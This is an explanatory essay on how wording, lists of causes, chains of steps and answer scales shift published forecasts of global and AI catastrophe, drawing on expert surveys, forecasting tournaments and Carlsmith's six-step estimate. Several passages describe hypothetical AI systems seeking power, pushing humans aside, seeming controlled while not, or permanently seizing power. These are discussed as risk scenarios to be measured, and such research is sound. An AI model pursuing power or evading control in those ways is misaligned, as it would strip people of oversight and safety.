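The Forecasting Research Institute encountered a different problem with detailed descriptions. In June 2025 it launched a panel of experts and skilled forecasters who regularly answer questions about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so careless answers are unlikely to explain the problem.

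One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030, listing many abilities for each. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and make a short song as good as one from a major record label. Some household robots could make coffee. The institute asked experts to predict what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. Their average predictions were 28% for the slow scenario and 23% for the rapid one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

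A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the slow scenario already required a lot of progress, so people who expected less progress had no option to choose. One of the report's authors replied that the words "best matching" covered slower progress too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The author agreed that the published results should include those words.

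The wording greatly affects what the figure means. Suppose a scenario lists ten abilities, each with an independent 80% chance of arriving by 2030. The chance that all ten arrive by then is only about 11%. But the scenario could still be the best match of the three in most possible futures, because a future with seven or eight of the abilities may resemble it more than it resembles the others. A reader who takes 23% as the chance that everything in the rapid scenario comes true is therefore likely to overestimate that chance, even if the experts made no error.

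The choice of scenarios may also have influenced the experts. Equal shares for the three scenarios would be 33% each, not far from the 28% and 23% the experts predicted for the outer two. If the institute had split slow progress into two scenarios, their combined share might have been higher. We can't tell from the published averages whether the choice of scenarios had this effect, because the experts may have sincerely expected the panel to be divided.

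A second objection was that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel will choose the rapid scenario, and a 40% chance that nobody will. The most likely share of votes is 100%, but the average share is 60%, and the expert could reasonably give either answer. The institute accepted this objection too and, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

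The dispute is about the speed of progress, not catastrophe. It also can't show that the detail raised or lowered anyone's estimate, because nobody saw a shorter version of the scenarios. The author who replied to the critic said the panel included tests of framing and that the institute would publish the results. Those tests could provide better evidence if they vary the detail in a scenario while keeping the event the same. AI Impacts may also provide more evidence, since it ran its survey again in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

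### The same question, with a list of causes

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, twice the researchers' median, but the mean was 10.2%, well below the researchers' 16.2%. The models' answers varied much less than the researchers' did, and included few of the very high figures that pull up the researchers' mean.

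Kauk used the survey's exact wording but added a question about which of four possible causes of the catastrophe was most likely. The prompt defined each cause and gave examples such as engineered diseases, automated warfare and AI systems that only appear to be under control. Each model received the whole prompt at once, so it had this list before giving a probability. The researchers had given their probabilities without the list.

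The models' question listed four possible causes, so their 10% is closer to an answer to an unpacked question. The gap between it and the researchers' 5% could reflect this difference in wording as well as a difference between people and models. Every model received the same wording apart from the order of the causes, so we can't tell whether the list raised the figure. In 88% of answers, the models named loss of control as the most likely main cause. The share of the risk they attributed to it could be lower, because a cause with a 40% share can be the most likely of four.

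Kauk describes the measurement as inexpensive and suggests varying the wording in future. Running the prompt with and without the list would be a simple test of unpacking in AI models, but a poor guide to how people respond. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect published estimates in the training data. A model that repeats a learned figure might give the same answer with or without the list, even if the list would change a person's judgment.

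## Do published catastrophe estimates add up across causes and steps?

The probabilities that doctors and search planners gave to the parts of a problem usually added up to more than the probability they gave to the whole. Published forecasts of global catastrophe show this pattern less clearly. In two well-known sets of forecasts, the total probability is higher than the sum of the probabilities for the listed causes, although the forecasters' judgments may still be subadditive.

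### Parts and totals in a forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast global disasters and tried to persuade one another. About half were specialists, and the rest were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

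The table shows the superforecasters' median answers, from a post by the institute and Rose Hadshar. The last column shows the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for existential catastrophe, from *The Precipice* (2020). Existential catastrophe means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a broader category than extinction.

| Cause | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years |
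|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered and natural pandemics | 1.8% | 0.012% | 3.3% |
| Other natural disasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| Everything else | not shown | not shown | 5.5% |
| Sum of the causes | 7.98% | 0.47% | 19% |
| Total, as stated | 9.05% | 1% | 16.7% |

The superforecasters judged the total risk in a separate question. Their total for catastrophe is about one percentage point higher than the sum of the four causes, and their total for extinction is more than twice the sum. The four causes leave out others, such as climate change and technologies that nobody has invented yet, so the higher totals don't by themselves show superadditivity.

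If the superforecasters had given "any other cause" of catastrophe 1.07%, the parts would have summed to exactly the 9.05% total. If they had given it 2%, the parts would have summed to 9.98%, and the forecasts would have been subadditive. A total that exceeds the sum of an incomplete list is therefore compatible with either additive or subadditive forecasts.

Missing causes are a less convincing explanation for the extinction figures, because they would need a probability of 0.53%, which is more than the superforecasters gave to AI. The gap is proportionally even larger for extinction by 2050. The medians were 0.03% for AI, 0.01% for nuclear war and 0.0014% for natural disasters, but the median for the total was 0.3%. Pandemics have no 2050 figure, but they could hardly fill the gap, since their figure for 2100 is only 0.012%.

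Part of the difference may come from using medians, which can fail to add up even when each forecaster's own estimates do. Suppose three forecasters each give a different cause 3% and the other two causes 0.1% each. Each forecaster's total is 3.2%, so the median total is also 3.2%. But the median for each cause is 0.1%, and these medians sum to 0.3%.

This problem would disappear if the forecasters ranked in the same order on every question, because the same person would then supply every median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others. The effect in the tournament is therefore probably much smaller than in this example.

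The pandemic figures also come from a different survey. The institute's funders worried that questions about engineered diseases could spread dangerous information, so the institute asked those questions only after the tournament, and not everyone answered. A small change in who answers can shift the median noticeably. The median for extinction from AI was 0.38% among all 88 superforecasters who judged it, but 0.225% among the 78 who also answered follow-up questions. Using the lower figure would reduce the sum of the parts from 0.47% to 0.32%.

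Another possibility is that 1% is a stock answer for something very unlikely. In the follow-up, superforecasters estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace human labor, had arrived by 2070. Their median was again 1%. If they think AI is the largest source of extinction risk, that assumption should have raised their estimate above 1%. But slightly different groups answered the two questions, and some people may have thought the second was only about extinction caused by AI.

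### What would settle it

The best test would compare each forecaster's total with the sum of that forecaster's estimates for the separate causes. Some answers would clearly violate additivity even without a figure for other causes. If a forecaster's estimates for the named causes sum to 12% but the total is 9%, the estimates are subadditive unless the forecaster expects the causes to overlap a great deal. Overlap is a small problem for the medians. If the four causes were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 7.78%, compared with the sum of 7.98%.

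A forecaster whose total is higher than the sum would be harder to classify. Researchers would need that person's estimate for "any other cause", and would have to ask only about the first catastrophe, as in the flood example. They should also ask some people for the total first and others for the parts first. Participants in the tournament had four months of discussion (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*), so some may have noticed a mismatch and corrected it.

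The specialists' figures are even less useful for this purpose. Their median estimates were 20% for catastrophe from any cause and 6% for extinction. The medians for AI were 12% and 3%, but these came only from the AI specialists, while the totals came from specialists in several fields. Subtracting the AI figures from the totals therefore wouldn't show what anyone thought about the remaining causes.

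Forecasts on Metaculus, a public prediction site, have the same problem. In a discussion of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a reader noticed that the site's forecasts for separate causes added up to about 14%. Someone from Metaculus replied that the site's forecast for a catastrophe of any kind was higher, but that different people had answered each question. Another commenter pointed out that the causes could overlap, since several catastrophes could happen by 2100.

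### Ord's one in six

Ord's figures, by contrast, all come from one person, and his causes sum to 19%, which is more than his total of one in six, or 16.7%. *Critical review of The Precipice* points out that most of the risk not due to AI or engineered pandemics comes from unforeseen and "other" human-caused risks, which Ord put at one in 30 and one in 50.

Overlap and rounding can explain the difference. If Ord's risks were independent, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 17.8%, or one in 5.6, which rounds to one in six. Ord also didn't intend the numbers to be exact. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes the caveat that "their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude".

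This is weak evidence that Ord is immune to subadditivity, since anyone who puts all the figures in one table can make them fit. But the table helps explain the tournament results. Without the row for everything else, Ord's causes would sum to about 13.5%, well below his stated total. A reader who saw only that shorter list might conclude that his estimates were superadditive, though the full set is not.

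### Lists of routes and chains of steps

The probability of an AI catastrophe can also be split up in two ways. One is to list routes to the catastrophe, any of which would be enough. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) takes this approach, describing several ways an AI system could become powerful and several points at which it might turn against people. If routes don't overlap, their probabilities are added. The other way is to list steps that must all happen and multiply their probabilities.

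In the forecasting tournament, teams with higher estimates listed ways a catastrophe could happen, such as engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. One of these teams wrote that a single careless actor would be enough. Teams with lower estimates pointed to what an AI system would have to do, including finding and killing people in remote places.

The choice between adding routes and multiplying steps matters because people tend to avoid extreme probabilities, which can make a sum too high and a product too low. Suppose someone never answers below 5% or above 95%. If there are ten routes that don't overlap, each with a true probability of 1%, the total should be 10%, but this person will answer 5% for each and get 50%. If there are ten required steps, each with a true probability of 99%, the product should be about 90%, but this person will answer 95% for each and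 get about 60%.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes this objection to lists of routes and adds that people rarely sum explicit figures for every route. More often, they say that a catastrophe could happen in many ways, which leaves the listener with the impression that the total is large. But a long list is misleading only if people overestimate the probability of its items. If there are ten real routes, someone who considers only the most familiar one will underestimate the risk.

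### Five scenarios and "other"

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked researchers to judge a list of this kind. They sent the survey to 135 people working on AI safety and governance in 2020, and 75 replied. The researchers were asked to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and they divided the probability among five scenarios and "other scenarios".

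In the first scenario, a single hostile system quickly takes over the world. In the second, many systems seek influence and eventually push humans aside. In the third, AI pursues goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans gradually lose influence. The fourth is a war made worse by AI, and the fifth is deliberate misuse of AI.

The mean answers were between 15% and 18% for every named scenario, close to the 16.7% that an equal split across the six options would give, and 25% for "other". These even averages mostly reflect disagreement among the researchers rather than partition dependence, the pull towards equal shares for whatever a question lists. Individual answers were far from equal. Of the researchers, 96% gave at least one scenario 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three. Every scenario also had at least one researcher who gave it 70% or more.

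A weaker pull towards equal shares could still have affected the answers. For each option, answers differed from the mean by an average of 9 to 18 percentage points. This average would have been zero if everyone had chosen equal shares, and about 28 points if the researchers had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option. Sincere uncertainty, the pull, or both could explain a result between these extremes. Showing some researchers a list with the first scenario split in two would help distinguish these explanations.

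The researchers gave "other" 25%, more than any named scenario, whereas students in the fault-tree experiment gave "all other problems" far too little. Some researchers described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had never appeared in public. People who study a subject closely may be more aware of what a list leaves out, although nobody can check whether 25% was enough.

The survey also shows how misleading it can be to add medians. The researchers' median for the first three scenarios combined was 50%. Their separate medians for those scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%, which sum to at most 37.5%, so the combined median was at least a third higher than the sum. A similar effect could explain the whole gap in the tournament's catastrophe figures, where the total was 13% higher than the sum, but it would probably not be enough to explain the gap in the extinction figures.

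The survey can't show whether researchers give separate routes too much probability overall, because it assumed that a catastrophe had happened and asked only about its cause. The scenarios may also overlap, as Clarke acknowledged when discussing the survey on LessWrong. Better data are still scarce. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), earlier surveys had not established, among other things, which scenarios experts find most plausible.

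### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known estimate based on a chain of steps comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, giving each step a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened.

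The second column of figures in the table raises each of Carlsmith's probabilities by a tenth of its value, capped at 100%. The last column shows the median answers of superforecasters who reviewed the report and made their final forecasts in May 2023.

| Step | Carlsmith | Each step raised by a tenth | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan, understands how power works and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 71.5% | 80% |
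| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 88% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that seeks power but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 44% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 71.5% | 25% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 44% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
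| Product | 5.1% | 8.7% | 0.2% |

Raising the probability of every step by a tenth increases the product by about 70%, although no step rises by more than eight percentage points. Lowering every step by a tenth cuts the product to 2.7%. Carlsmith was aware of this sensitivity. Low and high estimates for the steps gave products from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations came to mind.

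In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, at least double the original figure. Modest changes to every step could produce that increase. The estimate would reach 10% if the probability of each of the first five steps rose by just over 13% of its value and the last rose to 100%. If only the fifth changed, it would have to rise from 40% to about 78%.

Carlsmith also tried to check whether the number of steps had affected the result. A version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, gives 4.6%, close to the original. This is mildly reassuring, but Carlsmith had already spent a long time thinking in terms of six steps, and admits that the exercise probably does little to remove the bias. It would be better to give each version to a separate group of people who hadn't seen either.

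### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that multiplying the probabilities of an event's steps usually makes the event seem too unlikely. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he gives the example of a forecast Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver named six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a total probability of about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but the probability in prediction markets was 74%.

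Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes. People may not adjust their estimates enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have happened. They may overlook other ways to reach the outcome. They also tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale, so adding enough steps can make almost anything look unlikely.

The first mistake can have a large effect. Suppose the world is equally likely to manage AI badly or well, and each of six steps has a 90% probability if it manages AI badly and a 20% probability if it manages AI well. The average for each step is 55%, and multiplying six of those gives 2.8%. But the correct probability that all six steps happen is 26.6%, because once the first few have happened, the world is almost certainly managing AI badly and the remaining steps are likely. Carlsmith did use conditional probabilities, which avoids this mistake only if they rise enough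 with each step.

The second mistake affects Carlsmith's estimate less. Carlsmith acknowledges that a catastrophe could happen without all six steps, so the product of the six probabilities is a lower bound. Carlsmith suggests adding a percentage point or two.

The pull towards the middle also seems to matter little here. Suppose each of Carlsmith's figures is a weighted average, with 90% of the weight on a sincere view and 10% on an even chance. Removing the pull would raise the 65%, 80% and 95% steps but lower the two 40% steps, so the product would rise only from 5.1% to 5.6%. A pull towards 50% reduces a product substantially when most of the true probabilities are high, but it would make the product too high for someone who thought most of the steps were very unlikely.

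### Is it really a fallacy?

Silver's example is weaker evidence than it seems. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and a wiki article on the multiple-stage fallacy accepts that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance. A 2% chance at the start is compatible with a 75% chance after four stages if those stages had a combined probability of about 2.7%, or roughly 40% each. Silver may have spread the probability wrongly over the stages but got the total right.

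Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied the probabilities of many steps to estimate the chance of being revived after being frozen. Kaufman responded in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought the criticism was wrong and complained that the fallacy's name makes it unclear whether the error is splitting an event into stages or making mistakes while doing so. Another participant in the discussion recalled that the best forecasters in a large forecasting project used this method all the time.

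Carlsmith defends estimating step by step by arguing that some events need many things to happen, and that a single overall estimate can hide this. Evidence that the step-by-step method is biased doesn't show that a single estimate is better. A person who judges an AI catastrophe directly may be influenced by how easily it comes to mind, and has no separate steps to check.

Estimates from the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report are some evidence of how the two methods differ. Their overall estimate was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the steps, according to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Yudkowsky's argument implies a gap in this direction. But multiplying medians, like adding them, can produce a gap even when each person's overall estimate equals the product of their own estimates for the steps.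 Suppose three people judge two steps. The first gives them 100% and 10%, the second 10% and 100%, and the third 10% and 10%. The median of their products is 10%, but the product of the medians for the steps is 1%.

To find out whether the steps lowered the superforecasters' estimates, we would have to compare each person's product with their own direct estimate. The survey included a question about whether the two differed and in which direction, but Carlsmith's summary doesn't include a tally of the answers. Someone who has just multiplied six numbers may also be reluctant to give a very different figure, so it would be better to ask for the direct estimate first, or to ask different people for it.

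A further objection is that the estimate depends on which outcome is split into steps. Eli Lifland argues in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith treats safety as the default and asks what would have to go wrong. We could instead ask what would have to go right for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that took many steps, multiplying their probabilities would make safety look unlikely. Nate Soares has a similar concern about splitting the risk into required steps. Carlsmith did write a version of the argument in positive terms, but it only reversed each statement ("it won't be possible to build such systems") and kept the same structure.

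### When details are a burden

Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* had earlier warned about the opposite error. Every detail that must be true needs its own evidence, but in an experiment it describes, 68% of people thought President Reagan was more likely to both provide support for unwed mothers and cut support to local governments than to provide support for unwed mothers. People made the same error about the earthquake and the flood.

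The two warnings are compatible because they apply to different tasks. People may give a detailed story too high a probability when they judge it as a whole, and too low a probability when they split it into steps and multiply the steps' probabilities. The true probability need not lie between the two answers, since a person could be badly wrong about both the story and its steps.

Carlsmith shares some of the worry about details, and writes that the scenario feels like "a very specific way things could go". Predictions of that kind usually turn out wrong, often for reasons nobody discussed. Carlsmith tried to allow for this in the probabilities, but it is hard to know how much to allow.

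A good reply to the warning about details is that some of them are only examples. If a story says that an AI system kills everyone with tiny self-replicating machines, a reader can reasonably reject it because such machines seem very unlikely. That doesn't necessarily lower the probability of extinction from AI, because the system might use another method. Some tournament forecasters made this argument when others stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone. They suggested that advanced AI could develop technologies nobody has thought of. But the claim that AI could use some other method also needs evidence. Otherwise, a person could reject every specific method as implausible and still give extinction from AI a high probability.

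## Which figure is closer to the truth, and how should the question be asked?

A list of causes that raises an estimate may be correcting people's neglect of some dangers or inflating a sound overall judgment. Both are plausible for rare events. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, writes that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once asked to think about it. A survey question already draws attention to the risk, so even the packed estimate, made without the list, could be too high.

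### Tests with a known answer

The best evidence would come from events whose probability or outcome researchers can check, but few studies use them. For causes of death, separate judgments came closer to the truth than the overall figure did, but for the outcomes of a heart attack they were too high.

If random error were the only problem, the packed figure would almost always be closer to the truth. In the model of Costello and Watts, people misread each memory with probability d. On average, the estimate for the whole is then off by d(1 − 2P), where P is the true probability, and the sum of the estimates for n parts is off by d(n − 2P). With three or more parts, the sum has the larger error for any P below 100%, and it is always too high on average. But in the causes-of-death study, the estimates for the three parts summed to 73%, when the true share was probably about 92%. Random error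 can't produce that shortfall, so people must also have underestimated some common ways of dying.

In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts people made before and after breaking a question down. In April 2019, 96 people judged how likely three things were to happen within 30 days: Theresa May calling an election, the head of Coca-Cola announcing a cannabis drink, and Rafael Nadal playing in a hard-court competition. For each, they then estimated how likely success would have to be for that person to act and how likely success actually was, before answering the original question again.

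About 30% changed their answers, and their Brier scores improved by an average of 0.05. The simplest version of this score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lowering a forecast from 40% to 33% for something that doesn't happen improves the score by about 0.05.

None of the three events happened, so any exercise that made people lower their figures would have made those figures more accurate. There was also no group that simply thought again without the exercise. The exercise split a person's decision into its motives and chances of success, rather than an event into its possible causes, so it is only weak evidence about the effect of listing ways a disaster could happen.

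Philip Tetlock's scenario exercises, described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), are better evidence of inflation. Experts worked through possible futures for countries such as Canada and Japan. Those who imagined more futures assigned more total probability, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures summed to well over 1. The effect was stronger among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than people with one big theory. Perhaps they were more willing to take each new scenario seriously.

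At most one of those futures could happen, so some of the figures must have been too high, but the total doesn't show which ones. An expert who had given a country's break-up only a 2% chance may have been right to raise that to 10%, and wrong not to lower the figure for things staying as they were.

Adding up separate judgments seems more likely to overstate a risk than listing its causes in a single question. A list is most likely to help when it includes a serious cause that people had missed, so it is probably more useful to members of the public judging AI risk than to researchers who already know the usual scenarios.

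No one can check an estimate of human extinction in the same way, and forecasters' records on other questions haven't settled whose estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Yet the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Questions that resolve by 2030 may show whether the more accurate forecasters hold different views about long-term risks, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

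### Changing the question

One remedy is to describe the alternative in as much detail as the disaster. A question that lists four ways for AI to cause a catastrophe could also list four ways for the century to pass without one. Support theory predicts that this will offset much of the rise, and people seem to become less biased when they explain how things could turn out differently. It also helps with the pull towards giving each listed outcome an equal share. Equal shares would put the starting probability of catastrophe at 80% if four disasters were listed against a single "no catastrophe", but at 50% if four outcomes were listed on each side.

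But 50% is still far above what most people believe, so the balanced question still pulls estimates up. It is also easier to match the number of items than their strength. A far-fetched item on the safe list, such as every AI company going bankrupt, could make safety seem less likely, much as naming horses lowered the estimate that a child hates some types of pets.

Another remedy is to require figures for exclusive cases to sum to 100%. This removes the surplus, but the result still depends on the list of cases. Suppose an expert gives the status quo 80% and all change 20%, then imagines four kinds of change and gives them a total of 70%, leaving the status quo at 80%. Scaling these figures to total 100% gives the status quo 53% and change 47%, so imagining the scenarios has still more than doubled the expert's figure for change. The house officers' answers also had to total 100%, and the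 longer list of diagnoses still raised their figure for the same illnesses.

A safer method has two steps. People first judge the probability of a catastrophe against no catastrophe, then divide that probability among the possible causes. Because the total is already fixed, listing the causes can't inflate it, but it also can't correct the total if someone overlooked an important cause in the first step. Researchers could let people revise the total at the end and publish both figures. When Hill's search planners judged the total again, their estimate rose only slightly.

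Asking for frequencies reduces subadditivity in some experiments, but it suits events that happen often. Nobody can count catastrophes in 1,000 centuries like this one, so a question about 1,000 imaginary centuries may only be a longer way of asking for a probability. Even for familiar events, frequencies don't solve every problem. When 409 American forensic psychiatrists judged how likely patients were to harm someone, they gave lower figures on scales with more room for small probabilities, even when the question asked for frequencies.

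Researchers can also give different groups different lists and compare the answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) used a similar approach for forecasts of AI progress, in which some questions asked for a year and others for a probability. The wording affected the answers to every prediction question, so the researchers averaged the answers from the two versions.

Averaging works well if the versions err in opposite directions. But if the true risk is 5% and two lists produce answers of 8% and 12%, the average of 10% is further from the truth than the first answer. Publishing the separate results alongside the average is therefore better.

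This approach also needs many participants. Testing three versions would require more than 2,200 to have a good chance of detecting differences as small as the one in AI Impacts' surveys, while the forecasting tournament had 169. Researchers could test the wording on the public first, but experts might respond differently.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, also recommend practice. Forecasters would learn to avoid mistakes such as judging a war in the next three years less likely than a war in a particular one of those years. They would also practise on simulated worlds, where researchers know the right answers. The simulated worlds matter because people can learn to make their probabilities consistent without making them more accurate.

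### Repairing the answers afterwards

A researcher who has already collected inconsistent answers can replace them with the nearest consistent set. In the flood example, the probabilities of the causes added up to 12 points more than the probability of the whole. If the nearest set is the one with the smallest sum of squared changes, the gap is divided equally among the five figures, so each cause falls by 2.4 points and the whole rises by 2.4.

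| What people judged | Original | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| A flood from a river | 9% | 6.6% |
| A flood from a storm surge | 6% | 3.6% |
| A flood from a dam failure | 3% | 0.6% |
| A flood from another cause | 4% | 1.6% |
| Sum of the causes | 22% | 12.4% |
| A flood | 10% | 12.4% |

This adjustment reduces the total squared error of the five figures by the same amount whether or not a flood happens, and whatever causes it. The reduction is the squared gap divided by the number of figures, or 144/5 = 28.8 squared percentage points. An individual figure can still become less accurate, however. If there is no flood, the adjusted 12.4% is a worse forecast than the original 10%.

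The method also treats a change of 2.4 points as equally serious for every figure, although it removes four-fifths of the dam failure's probability and only about a quarter of the river's. A cause that started at 2% would fall below zero without a further rule. Ratios may be a better way to measure changes for very rare disasters, but they give a different answer for the whole. The arithmetic can make the figures consistent, but someone still has to decide which ones to trust most.

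Researchers can also give more weight to people whose original answers were more consistent. Christopher Karvetski, David Mandel and colleagues tested a combination of adjustment and weighting in 2013 and improved accuracy by up to 30% compared with a simple average. Weighting can reduce the influence of people who answer 50% because they have no idea. Someone who gives 50% to each of four mutually exclusive causes has a total of 200% and will get little weight.

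In 2018, Mandel, Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami reported an experiment in which intelligence analysts judged probabilities that the researchers could check. Making each analyst's answers consistent and then combining them across analysts reduced the average error by 61%. That figure includes the benefit of combining judgments, so it overstates how much making the answers consistent would help one person.

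These results are encouraging, but weighting could cause problems for extinction estimates. Suppose one forecaster puts the whole at 1% and the parts at 2% in total, while another puts the whole at 30% and the parts at 40%. Weighting by the gap in percentage points would favour the first forecaster, whose gap is one point rather than ten, even though the first forecaster's parts sum to twice the whole and the second's to only about 1.3 times. This could lower a group's estimate just because people who give small figures have less room for large gaps.

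A gentler approach is to show people what their figures imply and let them decide what to change. A reader of Morris's post gives the example of someone who puts the risk from all biological threats at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8%. The surveyor would point out that these figures make natural pandemics 80% of the biological risk. People could then correct whichever figure they trust less, though some might change whichever is easier to change.

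### Separating the writers from the estimators

People who have spent weeks writing a disaster scenario may find it hard to judge its probability calmly. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose giving the two jobs to different people. One team would write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, who estimate risks for a living, would then judge how likely each scenario was and how much damage it would do. An agency would combine the estimates, publish them and order another scenario.

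The idea draws on an American programme that requires insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. Carpenter and colleagues argue that such exercises make analysts consider disasters that have never happened and might otherwise be neglected, while independent underwriters can limit inflated estimates by rejecting scenarios that are frightening but implausible.

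Underwriters have no stake in the story, so their independence should reduce the writers' influence, but they still read the story. The students who judged a flood caused by an earthquake hadn't written that scenario either, and they still gave it a higher probability than a flood from any cause. Dividing the labour therefore doesn't protect against this error. Carpenter and colleagues also present a mathematical model, not an experiment with real underwriters.

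Adding up the estimates is also a problem, because if the underwriters avoid assigning very small probabilities, each new scenario will inflate the total further. The model allows for errors in the estimated losses but assumes that they average zero, whereas estimated probabilities of rare events tend to be too high.

The event the underwriters are judging is also unclear. An attack at one address on one morning has almost no chance of happening exactly as described, so a useful estimate must also cover similar attacks. But then two car-bomb scenarios may cover many of the same attacks, so their probabilities can't simply be added.

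Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the writers may favour dramatic scenarios or ones that resemble familiar disasters, but argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. That seems right for finding dangers and planning responses, but a longer list doesn't necessarily give a better estimate of the total risk. A separate group could estimate the overall risk as a check on the sum.

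### Percentages and odds

The answer scale can distort estimates even when the description of the event stays the same. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, people judged how likely psychiatric patients were to harm someone, and their answers depended strongly on the form of the scale. Forensic clinicians showed the same pattern in a second study, so professional experience didn't remove it.

A much larger difference appeared in a public survey connected with the forecasting tournament. Respondents first answered in percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The researchers later asked the same people to fill in the X in "1 in X", after showing them examples of other probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime risk of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president. The medians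 fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

The first of these changes is a factor of 750,000, while the largest ratio in the experiments on doctors and search planners was less than 4. But the second survey changed both the scale and the information people saw, so we can't tell from the result how much each change mattered.

| | No example risks | Example risks |
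|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | First survey | Not tested |
| Answer as "1 in X" | Not tested | Second survey |

A better test would randomly assign different people to the four combinations of answer scale and examples (shown or not shown). If the examples alone explained the fall, people who saw them should give tiny figures even when answering in percentages. If the scale alone explained it, the examples should make no difference. Using different people would also help because some of those who answered both surveys may have taken the second as a hint that their first answers were too high.

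The examples may have helped people by showing them how small a risk can be. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger asks the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. She first guesses less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changes her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's figure of about 1 in 50,000. The lightning figure improved her estimate, but it was fairly close to the right answer, and a figure for a rarer event might have misled her.

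Karger also describes a later test that left out the lowest examples, and several people then chose the lowest remaining number. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list, in which case their answers depended on where the list stopped. The median of 1 in 15 million may therefore be no better a measure of the public's beliefs than 5%.

Percentages can also mislead by making a risk seem too small. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of it causing human extinction at about 15%. People usually see percentages used for fairly common events, such as rain or an election result, so they may read 15% as "probably not".

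As of Karger's 2024 interview, the researchers hadn't tried the second format on superforecasters or experts. Both groups may be less sensitive to the format, since many had thought about these risks before and superforecasters work with probabilities regularly. But even a thousandth of the public's shift would change an estimate by a factor of 750.

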